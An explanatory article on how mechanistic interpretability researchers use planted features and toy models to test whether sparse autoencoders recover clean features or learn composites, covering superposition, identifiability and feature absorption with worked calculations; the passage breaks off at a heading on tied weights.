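# Testing whether interpretability methods can tell clean features from composite ones, using planted ground truth

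## Features, conditional rules and tests with a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Many of its methods split a network's internal activity into parts called features, each of which should stand for a single thing, such as Arabic script or words that begin with S. A standard tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, returns a list of features for any network but does not guarantee that each one stands for a single thing. To test for this, researchers build artificial data or train small models around features and rules they chose in advance, then run the method and compare its output with the rules.

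### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a network represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word), often with hundreds or thousands of entries. Interpreting the list one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Describing one takes several unrelated conditional rules, which are statements of the form "when this condition holds, the feature fires".

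The usual remedy is to look at directions instead. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activations a as approximately a weighted sum:

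a ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present in the current input.

It is unclear how far this is true of real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute, which Lee and colleagues consider a weakness. The dispute matters less for artificial data, because the experimenter makes the data linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore treat *SynthSAEBench*, their suite of 16,384 artificial features, as a lower bound, because a method that fails when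 the hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on such data is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a language model than failure is.

If feature directions had to be at right angles, d dimensions could hold only d features. In superposition, a model stores more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature fires, those with overlapping directions appear to fire a little too. Interference stays low as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because such features rarely fire at the same time.

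The classic demonstration came from the AI company Anthropic. Nobody knew the true features of a real network, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented some. Their input x was a list of n numbers, one per feature, each usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A tiny network compressed the list into fewer dimensions with h = Wx and then rebuilt it with

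x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers had marked as important.

With five features that fire often and two dimensions to store them in, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. When each feature fires on only about one input in twenty, the network keeps all five and arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature firing at strength 1 registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as −0.81 on each of the two far corners. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias reduces the positive ones. Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more than two features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that fit can be exponential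 in the number of neurons, even if every feature must remain readable by a linear probe.

Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons because, with more feature directions than neuron axes, each axis cuts across several features. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, even though no feature directions overlap. Some neurons also appear polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure polysemanticity, concludes that most neurons shared between the financial and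 the riverside "bank" encode the word form and not its sense. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that researchers train on the activations of another, much more complex network. It rebuilds each list of activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. The method comes from sparse coding, which researchers used in the 1990s to break natural images into parts. The use of sparse autoencoders against superposition grew quickly after 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A year later, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion training points and dictionaries of 512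 to 131,072 latents.

The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activations a by a matrix E and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. A nonlinearity σ, in the simplest case ReLU, then sets the negative numbers to zero:

f = σ(E(a − b) + c)

Here b and c are learned biases, and f lists how strongly each latent fires. Next comes the decoder. Every latent has a direction of its own, a column of the matrix D, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to f:

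â = Df + b

A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it writes. A latent can therefore fire on exactly the right inputs and still write the wrong thing.

Training adjusts all of this to reduce a loss, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give in a general form. Without an optional term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent, it is

L = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

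The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original design, S is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activation sizes. It stands in for L0, the number of active latents, which is what the penalty is meant to reduce. A small change in the weights almost never changes L0, so L0 provides no useful gradient for training.

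L1 is an imperfect substitute. Training could lower the penalty by making every activation smaller and every decoder column longer, with no gain in sparsity, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. Shrinkage, where the penalty pulls activations below their correct values, is harder to remove. In an example from a reader's comment under the Conjecture report, a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its output. An output of 2 gives a loss of 2, but the loss is lowest, at 1.75, when the output is 1.5.

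Top-k autoencoders avoid the problem. They keep the k largest latents on each input, set the others to zero and drop the penalty, so the loss is reconstruction error alone and the researcher chooses the sparsity directly.

Both versions of the loss favour a close reconstruction from few or weakly active latents, and neither has a term for concepts, so training will tend to merge two features into one latent if that lowers the loss. Two named forms of this error are absorption and hedging. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent includes its direction there. In hedging, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

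### Why researchers plant features

In a language model, such errors are hard even to identify. One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. Yet on several examples of the Arabic prefix for "the", it does not fire, and a different Arabic-script latent fires instead. The activations alone do not show whether the autoencoder is at fault or the network itself handles the prefix separately. This was an easy case, chosen because a program can recognise Arabic by its characters. Bricken and colleagues note that a latent for text about fantasy games would allow no such simple check.

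Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) explain in *Sparse Transformer* that without ground truth, nobody can tell whether a recovered feature is a genuine unit of the network's computation or an artifact of the decomposition. Scores computed on language models stand in for ground truth, and checking those scores requires autoencoders of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models can provide such autoencoders.

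Planting features provides the missing ground truth. The experimenter draws a set of directions and gives each one a firing rule and a range of strengths. For every artificial sample, a program determines which features fire, adds up their directions and passes only the sum to the autoencoder. The experimenter keeps the directions and the log of firings, and compares both with the latents after training.

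The Conjecture report was an early test of this kind. Sharkey and his co-authors planted twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, made some features more common than others and correlated their firings. They then measured how close each planted direction was to the nearest learned one. The autoencoder recovered the planted features almost completely, with dictionaries from one to eight times the necessary size and L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. The researchers had half expected it to find directions that reconstructed the data well but had little to do with the planted ones.

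In the same report, setting the L1 penalty too low gave good reconstruction but poor feature recovery, so a low reconstruction error did not show that the features were right. Results on a real six-layer language model were unclear, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. One author later called that part underwhelming and blamed too little training.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used harder data, and the earlier warning became one of its main findings. It planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with two per dimension in the 2022 report. Three newer kinds of autoencoder accounted for 67 to 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the planted features. A plain top-k autoencoder recovered nearly all of them, but the paper reports this for only one of its two ways of generating the data.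 The encouraging 2022 result was real, but it seems to have depended a good deal on mild conditions.

A weakness of artificial activations is that they don't come from processing language. One alternative is to plant rules in an actual language model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to follow randomly drawn decision rules, so they know which parts of an input should determine the output, but not how each model carries out its rule internally.

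Korznikov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer's main processing block to fire at once. They used those neurons as the reference. An autoencoder with the same number of latents, and the same number active at once, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the neurons' output directions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers did not choose what the neurons respond to, so the reference is known but not planted.

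### Clean features, composites and the four outcomes

Suppose an experimenter plants two features, one with direction s that fires when a word starts with S, and one with direction w that fires when the word is "short". The word "snake" produces the activation s, and "short" produces s + w. A feature is clean if it corresponds to a single planted rule, both in when it fires and in what it represents. Here a clean result would be a latent along s that fires on both words and a latent along w that fires only on "short".

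Suppose the autoencoder returns a latent that fires on "short" and writes s + w, while the S latent does not fire on that word. This latent is a learned composite, because the method merged features that were planted separately. The autoencoder still reconstructs the data perfectly, using one active latent on "short" where the clean answer needs two.

A planted composite is a feature into which the experimenter deliberately merged two or more rules. In the example, the experimenter might give "short" its own direction that stands for both facts, and never add s separately on that word. A single latent that combines both facts, which was an error before, would now be correct, and a method that split it in two would be wrong.

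If the merged direction is s + w at a fixed strength, both designs produce the same data, and no method that works from the activations alone could tell them apart. The experimenter therefore has to make the data differ, for instance by letting the strengths of s and w vary independently on "short" when the features are separate and making them vary together when the features are merged.

Crossing what the experimenter planted with what the method reports gives four outcomes.

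| | Method reports a clean feature | Method reports a composite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Experimenter planted a clean feature** | Correct: clean feature recovered | Error: learned composite |
| **Experimenter planted a composite** | Error: planted composite missed | Correct: planted composite recovered |

"Reports" is shorthand, because an autoencoder doesn't label its latents this way. The researcher has to infer the label from a latent's activations and direction.

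A fair test needs both rows of the table, because a method that splits everything as finely as possible could do well on the top row but would fail the bottom one, and a method that merges freely would do the reverse. The artificial data in the Conjecture report, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and SynthSAEBench consists only of separately planted directions. These experiments can therefore show when a method wrongly combines separate directions, but not whether it would correctly identify a real composite.

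## Planting clean and composite features

To plant composite features, the experimenter must define what merging two rules means. The answer key must record each feature's direction, when the feature fires, and whether a matching latent counts as clean or composite. That last label depends on how finely the key divides concepts. A latent for red triangles is clean if the key lists "red triangle" as one feature, and composite if it lists "red" and "triangle" separately. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define the requirement that a latent represent one concept relative to a fixed set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Researchers can check this requirement directly in synthetic or supervised settings, but not in an ordinary language model.

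### Three ways to merge two rules

The usual example is coloured shapes, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes from Thorpe's 1989 discussion of neural codes. With five colours and three shapes, a network could give each of the 15 pairs its own neuron. It could also use eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, and switch on two at a time.

Olah treats these as two different sets of features, and the difference affects what later layers can compute. With a neuron per pair, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With separate colour and shape neurons, no choice of weights does this, because the weighted sums for the two wanted pairs always add up to the same total as those for the two unwanted pairs. Olah also points out that a linear probe would find "red" in the network with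 a neuron per pair, even though that network has no red feature, so a successful probe for "red" doesn't prove that "red" belongs in the answer key.

A neuron for red triangles is a conjunction. It fires only when a shape is both red and a triangle, and it has its own direction. A disjunction fires when either condition holds, and it writes the same direction in both cases. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a latent that looks like a disjunction, in an autoencoder trained on text embeddings. It fires on mathematical transforms and also on questions about the Transformers franchise. A larger autoencoder had separate latents for these, which suggests that the smaller one merged them, but the features weren't planted, so there is no ground truth to confirm this. Two features can also merge in effect because they always fire together, even if each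 has its own direction.

The table shows what each design adds to the activations, with a, b, c and d standing for directions.

| What the experimenter plants | A holds alone | B holds alone | Both hold | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate features | a | b | a + b | Two clean features |
| A conjunction | nothing | nothing | c | One composite, "A and B" |
| A disjunction | d | d | d | One composite, "A or B" |
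| Two features that always fire together | never happens | never happens | a + b | One composite, if the proportions are fixed |

### Two sets of two features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty favors learning composites that nobody planted. If two features often fire together, one latent for the combination incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two latents for its parts. Till also expected that latents used for common combinations would be unavailable for rarer features, which the autoencoder might then miss altogether.

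A few weeks later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using about the smallest dataset that allows it. The dataset has two sets of two features, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contains exactly one x and one y, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Each active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. The x and y in an input always have the same strength in one version of the data and independent strengths in the other.

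The researchers first trained a toy model, of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, to compress the four numbers into two and then rebuild the original four. They then trained autoencoders with four latents on the compressed numbers. Because x₁ and x₂ never occur together, the toy model stored them in opposite directions on one axis, and it did the same with y₁ and y₂ on a perpendicular axis. The clean solution has one latent for each of these four directions.

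Suppose an input contains x₁ and y₁, both at strength 1. With clean latents, the east latent and the north latent each fire at 1, so L1 is 2. The input lies to the north-east, √2 from the centre, so a single north-east latent can reconstruct it with an activation of 1.41, which lowers L1 by 29%. The number of active latents also falls from two to one, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this drop as the reason an autoencoder may learn "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

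The autoencoders mostly learned the pairs. Anders and colleagues show five autoencoders trained with identical settings on the equal-strength data. All five had latents pointing off the axes, and only one found any planted feature. On the independent-strength data, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, across learning rates and L1 penalties that each varied a hundredfold. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found planted features, but other runs with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

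Till had proposed penalising latents whose directions are not at right angles. Anders and colleagues tried two versions of this penalty, and neither helped. One added the average cosine similarity between latents to the loss, but the autoencoders still learned the same pairs. North-east, south-east, south-west and north-west are spaced exactly like north, east, south and west, so a penalty on the angles between latents cannot favour one set over the other.

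The other version, which used absolute values as Till had suggested, led either to the same pairs or to latents that collapsed onto one another. Suppose two latents both point north while the remaining two point east and west. For one of the north latents, the absolute similarities with the other three add up to 1. It would be useful pointing south, but to get there it has to turn through a diagonal, where the sum rises to 2.12. The latent stays where it is because turning increases the penalty.

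Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of inputs contain only one feature, because the pairs could be seen as the natural features of the data when every input contains one. In this version, each feature appears alone on 18.75% of inputs and each pair appears on 6.25%. More of the best runs found the planted features than when every input contained a pair, but no choice of learning rate and penalty made this reliable.

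We can calculate how much of this the L1 penalty explains. The table gives the average L1 per input, assuming the toy model stores every feature at length one and the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

| Data | Latents for single features | Latents for pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 |

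With independent strengths, the reduction in the penalty shrinks to about 6%, because a point that is further east than north needs a second pair latent to correct the first. Pair latents do badly when a feature appears on its own. Reconstructing a point due east takes both the north-east and the south-east latent, and the penalty is 1.41 times that of a single east latent. The clean solution therefore has the lower penalty in the 75% version, so many autoencoders probably missed it because training got stuck, not because of the penalty. Till noticed something similar in the comments under the post. On the equal-strength data, few of the autoencoders had reached the exact diagonals, which would have had the lowest loss, and Till suspected that such tiny networks are prone to local minima.

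The number of features also matters. Two sets of n features contain 2n single features but n² pairs with one feature from each set. For n = 2 there are four of each, so four latents can cover either the features or the pairs. For n = 10 there are 20 features, each on a tenth of the inputs, and 100 pairs, each on a hundredth. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the single features when n is large, except perhaps where two particular features rarely appear apart. A reader pointed out that the 2022 Conjecture report had already recovered planted features in a much larger setting. Anders replied that the report's scores were mostly averages over all features, which could hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones. That seems right, so a test for merging should score the correlated pair separately.

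### The dispute over the answer key

Other readers questioned whether the autoencoders had failed. One argued that nothing in the data identified the axes the researchers had chosen. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, and a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, so x₁ and y₁ are no more basic than their sum and difference. On this view, an autoencoder that finds four usable directions has succeeded.

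Another reader, Lawrence, thought the problem was worse than that, because the data favour the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal. When they are independent, the points fill a square, and Lawrence took its diagonals to be its principal directions (those in which the data vary most). Lawrence also said an autoencoder would use the diagonals because of the L1 comparison, 2 against 1.41.

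Anders agreed with Lawrence that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones the post had claimed, so the autoencoders had not really learned composites there. Anders wished the post had skipped straight to the independent strengths and, after another month of work, no longer thought this kind of dataset was the best way to study the problem. But Anders still held that learning the wrong axes would do harm in a language model, because if "the" is a real feature and the autoencoder returns only "the" in context A, "the" in context B and "the" in context C, it is unclear how anyone would recover "the".

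The objections are decisive for the equal-strength data. An input with x₁ and y₁ both at strength 0.5 is a point halfway along the north-east diagonal, and nothing else in the data shows that it has two parts. The researchers had in effect planted four composite features and then scored the autoencoders against an answer key of four clean ones.

I'd be slower to give up the independent-strength data.

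The L1 penalty favours the diagonals by a small margin. They are not principal directions in the strict sense, because a square varies equally in every direction. The data also contain some information about the planted axes. How far east a point lies gives no information about how far north it is, whereas a point far out along one diagonal must be close to the middle of the other. A method that looks for statistically independent directions, such as independent component analysis, could in principle use this to recover the planted axes. The pairs in this version are therefore real learned composites, though in a very small and unusual setting.

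### What activations can identify

The equal-strength data are a case of a general problem called identifiability, which is whether the data determine the answer at all. It came up with the word "short", where merged and separate features could produce the same data. In general, if two features with directions a and b always fire together, at strengths z and rz, their joint contribution is

za + rzb = z(a + rb),

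which is one strength multiplied by one direction. A disjunction leads to the same result by another route. If rules A and B both write the direction d, with strengths z₁ and z₂, the activations contain only (z₁ + z₂)d. In both cases, unless the experimenter changes the data so that the rules come apart, the key has to count one composite as the correct answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more broadly that, without additional assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. One such assumption is that the features' strengths are independent.

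Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary of features is unique under certain assumptions. Every activation must be a sum of at most K features, the feature directions must be distinct enough that the features can be recovered from the sum, and strengths must vary freely within every combination of K features. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every activation exactly from at most K latents must then be the original one. A smaller dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly only if it uses at least 2K latents on some inputs.

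Their illustration is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". One word is enough until the person wants to mention a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The pair latents in the compass example have the same weakness, but the theorem doesn't cover that example. With equal strengths, each pair is confined to a line, and in both versions x₁ and x₂ point in opposite directions, so equal amounts of them would cancel out.

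For dictionaries too small to hold every feature, Peng and colleagues also need each feature to be absent at least some fixed fraction of the time that any other is present. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) likewise assumes that features seldom occur together and that their directions are well separated. Data that comfortably meet such conditions have a definite answer, but they give a method little incentive to merge features. A harder test would have two features fire together on, say, 95% of occasions, which gives a method an incentive to merge them while the remaining 5% still show that there are two.

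The directions of the planted features matter, as well as when the features fire. Barez and colleagues explain that when directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of the same features can produce identical activations. Even when only one combination fits, an autoencoder may not find it. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the usual encoder, which is close to linear, is probably too simple to compute the right combination even with a known dictionary.

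### Later tests

No published test seems to plant merged directions on purpose and label them as the correct answer. Several later tests include some parts of this design.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and divided them into 12 groups whose features tended to fire together. Their key lists only single features. They also compared pairs of autoencoders trained on the same data and found that latents the two agreed on were more likely to match a planted feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But some latents appeared in both autoencoders and matched nothing planted, so agreement between autoencoders cannot replace a key.

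*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes a useful control in which up to 100 features each fire independently on a fifth of inputs, so they occur together only by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses Boolean combinations of two or three planted features as probe labels, but the activations are still sums of separate directions. Outside synthetic data, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder, but there was no ground truth to show which autoencoder's latents are right.

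Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted conjunctions in the rules for when features fire, but not in the features' directions. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions. In a chosen share of feature pairs, the second feature (the child) fires only if its own random switch and the first feature's (the parent's) are both on. Each feature still adds its own direction, so the correct answer for each pair is two clean features.

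An autoencoder counts as recovering the dictionary if every planted feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counts as merging two features if its direction is within 0.05 of a weighted sum of their directions, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine similarity to each feature is at most 0.9. The north-east latent would count as a merge, with a similarity of 0.71 to both north and east.

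In 200 training runs, Plascencia found no full recoveries and no merges. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the best match for a typical planted feature was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. These latents would not have fit either category in a scoring scheme limited to "clean" and "composite". The runs used the original ReLU and L1 design with about four to eight features active at once, and other designs may behave differently.

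The closest thing to a labelled composite comes from image classifiers. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) combined a dataset of bird species with one of car models to make CUBCars, then trained classifiers that describe each class by at most five features from a small shared set. As a result, some features are used for both birds and cars. Such a feature almost certainly represents two concepts, which makes it a disjunction with a known label, although the merge arose during training and was not planted.

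The feature's output is a single number, so it does not show which concept made the feature fire. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore clustered the patterns of internal units that were on or off when the feature fired. This separated every feature shared between the datasets into a bird part and a car part with 100% accuracy on all the architectures they tried. The method could do this because it used more than the merged output. Birds and cars are also very easy to tell apart. The labels cover only merges across the two datasets, so they would miss a feature that combined two unrelated bird traits.

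## How nested rules cause absorption

In the compass example, neither feature in a pair implied the other. But concepts in language are often nested, so that a child feature fires only when its parent does. For example, every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that sparse autoencoders handle such pairs badly in language models. A latent for words starting with S can fail to fire on "short". They reproduced the error with planted features in a model small enough to work through by hand.

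### Four features and four latents

The four planted features have perpendicular directions of length one in a 50-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. Each feature fires at strength 1. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 fire on 5% each. Chanin and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on 100 million samples and gave it four latents, one for each feature.

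When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one rule so that feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 did. Feature 1 still fired on 5% of all inputs, so it accompanied feature 0 a fifth of the times feature 0 fired. The autoencoder again recovered features 2 and 3, but the other two latents changed.

| Latent | Fires when (encoder) | Writes (decoder) |
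| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Feature 0 fires and feature 1 does not | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 fires | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 3 fires | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 fires | Feature 2 |

Latent 1 is a learned composite that fires on the right inputs but writes two planted directions at once. Latent 0 writes a clean direction but fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs it should. A test has to check both decoders and firing to catch both faults.

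A single ReLU latent can follow the rule "feature 0 and not feature 1" because its encoder can subtract one feature from the other. If the encoder points along feature 0 minus feature 1, the latent's activation is 1 when only feature 0 is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are present.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

The arithmetic needs only the parent and the child, since the other two features add the same amount to both solutions.

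| Input | Share of inputs | Clean latents | Absorbed latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 75% | None active | None active |
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | Both latents at 1 | Child latent at 1.41 |
| **Average L1** | | **0.30** | **0.27** |
| **Average L0** | | **0.30** | **0.25** |

The child latent fires at 1.41, as the north-east latent did in the compass example. The average L1 is therefore 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the clean latents and 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 for the absorbed ones.

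Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.00003, so absorption lowered the loss by less than a millionth, but the autoencoder still learned it.

In the compass example, pair latents worked poorly when a feature appeared alone. Absorption avoids this problem because the parent has its own latent for the inputs where it appears alone, and the child never appears alone. If the two features were independent, the child would appear without the parent on 3.75% of inputs and with it on 1.25%, so a latent that always wrote both would be wrong on three quarters of the inputs containing the child.

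Chanin and colleagues also give an analytical proof. Here p and c are the parent and child directions, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

When the parent appears alone, its latent reads 1, the child latent reads 0, and the output is p. When both appear, the parent latent reads 1 − δ and the child latent reads 1, so the output is

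(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. The L1 on an input with both features is 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises, so lowering the loss increases absorption as long as the child sometimes fires.

The proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't show that full absorption beats every other dictionary. It also overstates the saving because it lets the child's decoder grow longer as δ rises, which gives an average L1 of 0.25 at full absorption instead of 0.27. With decoders held at length one, the L1 on an input with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ rises, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the conclusion holds.

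### Nested features in general

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches the same result without assuming that the data come from planted features. It derives conditions that every locally optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty, and a nested pair fails them unless the two directions are the same.

The proof above suggests that absorption happens because the parent latent is active whenever the child latent is. Training can therefore slightly reduce the parent latent's activation and add the missing part to the child's decoder, without pushing the parent's activation below zero. If the child sometimes appeared alone, the same change would require a negative activation, which the autoencoder can't produce.

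Absorption ends this instability by making the latents mutually exclusive. "Dog" and "labrador" become "dog other than a labrador" and "labrador". Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents are stable if each is inactive at least half the time. Feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a general one, produces the same kind of stability. On this account, absorption is feature splitting in which one of the narrower latents represents "none of the others".

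Dorrell also checked an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Among about 3,700 active latents, no pair broke the condition on the kind of English web text used in training. Some pairs did break it on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. On the French pages, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. We would expect this pattern if training removes nested pairs of latents on the training data, but it doesn't show which latents absorbed which features. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal method that can choose the best activations for each input, without the limits of an encoder.

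Real training may not reach such an optimum. Plascencia's autoencoders mostly missed the planted features. They learned no merged latents even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, and neither did 3,300 more autoencoders trained by a more usual procedure. These autoencoders had few clean latents in which absorption could begin. Absorption does occur in some models with more than one nested pair. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted a tree of features, and a standard autoencoder learned parent and child latents with very similar decoders.

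An autoencoder might also settle on absorption when a better solution exists. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that hierarchies can produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. Their analysis uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with one active feature, so it provides little evidence about a parent and child that fire together, as they do in the four-feature model.

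### Partial absorption

The four-feature model is unusually tidy because every feature has a fixed strength and the child never appears without its parent. Chanin and colleagues relaxed each condition in turn. In one run, the parent's strength varied slightly around 1. In another, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and without it the other 5%. The table gives sample activations from both runs.

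| Run | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95% together | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 95% together | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

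In what Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption, the child latent carries some of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fires weakly to supply the rest.

A child latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed proportion, so it can't track changes in the parent's strength. If its decoder has length one, an activation of 1.27 that supplies the child at strength 1 also supplies the parent at about 0.78. The parent latent then adds 0.22 to bring the parent to 1.00, or 0.12 to bring it to 0.90. When the parent's strength is 0.75, there is nothing left to add, so the parent latent stays inactive. When both features have strength 1, the total L1 is 1.49, more than the 1.41 of full absorption but well below the 2 of the clean solution.

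At strengths of 1.00 and 0.90, the parent latent fires at less than a quarter of the correct strength, but a check of only whether it fires would not detect the problem. The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues compute on language models also misses such cases, because it counts only inputs on which the main latents do not fire at all.

In the 95% run, the child latent absorbed less, about a third of the parent's direction. Absorption here adds reconstruction error when the child appears alone, because the child's latent still writes about 0.3 of the absent parent. How far absorption goes therefore depends on how heavily the loss weighs sparsity against accuracy. In a similar run with four times the L1 penalty, absorption was complete, and the parent latent never fired when both features were present. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a closed-form tipping point of this general kind for a parent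 with several children.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Dropping the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also trained a batch top-k autoencoder, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs so that k latents fire per input on average. They planted 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child fired on 60% of those, and the other ten features each fired independently on 15% of inputs. With k = 2, the parent and child latents again showed a clear absorption pattern.

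The clean solution needs an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input, which is more than the limit allows. Absorption lowers the average by 0.24, to 1.90, so the autoencoder can reconstruct everything within the limit only if it absorbs the parent.

With k = 3, both solutions would fit, and the reconstruction loss would no longer favour absorption. Raising k would help little in language models, because reconstruction is never perfect and an autoencoder can always use a freed latent for something else.

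### Tied weights

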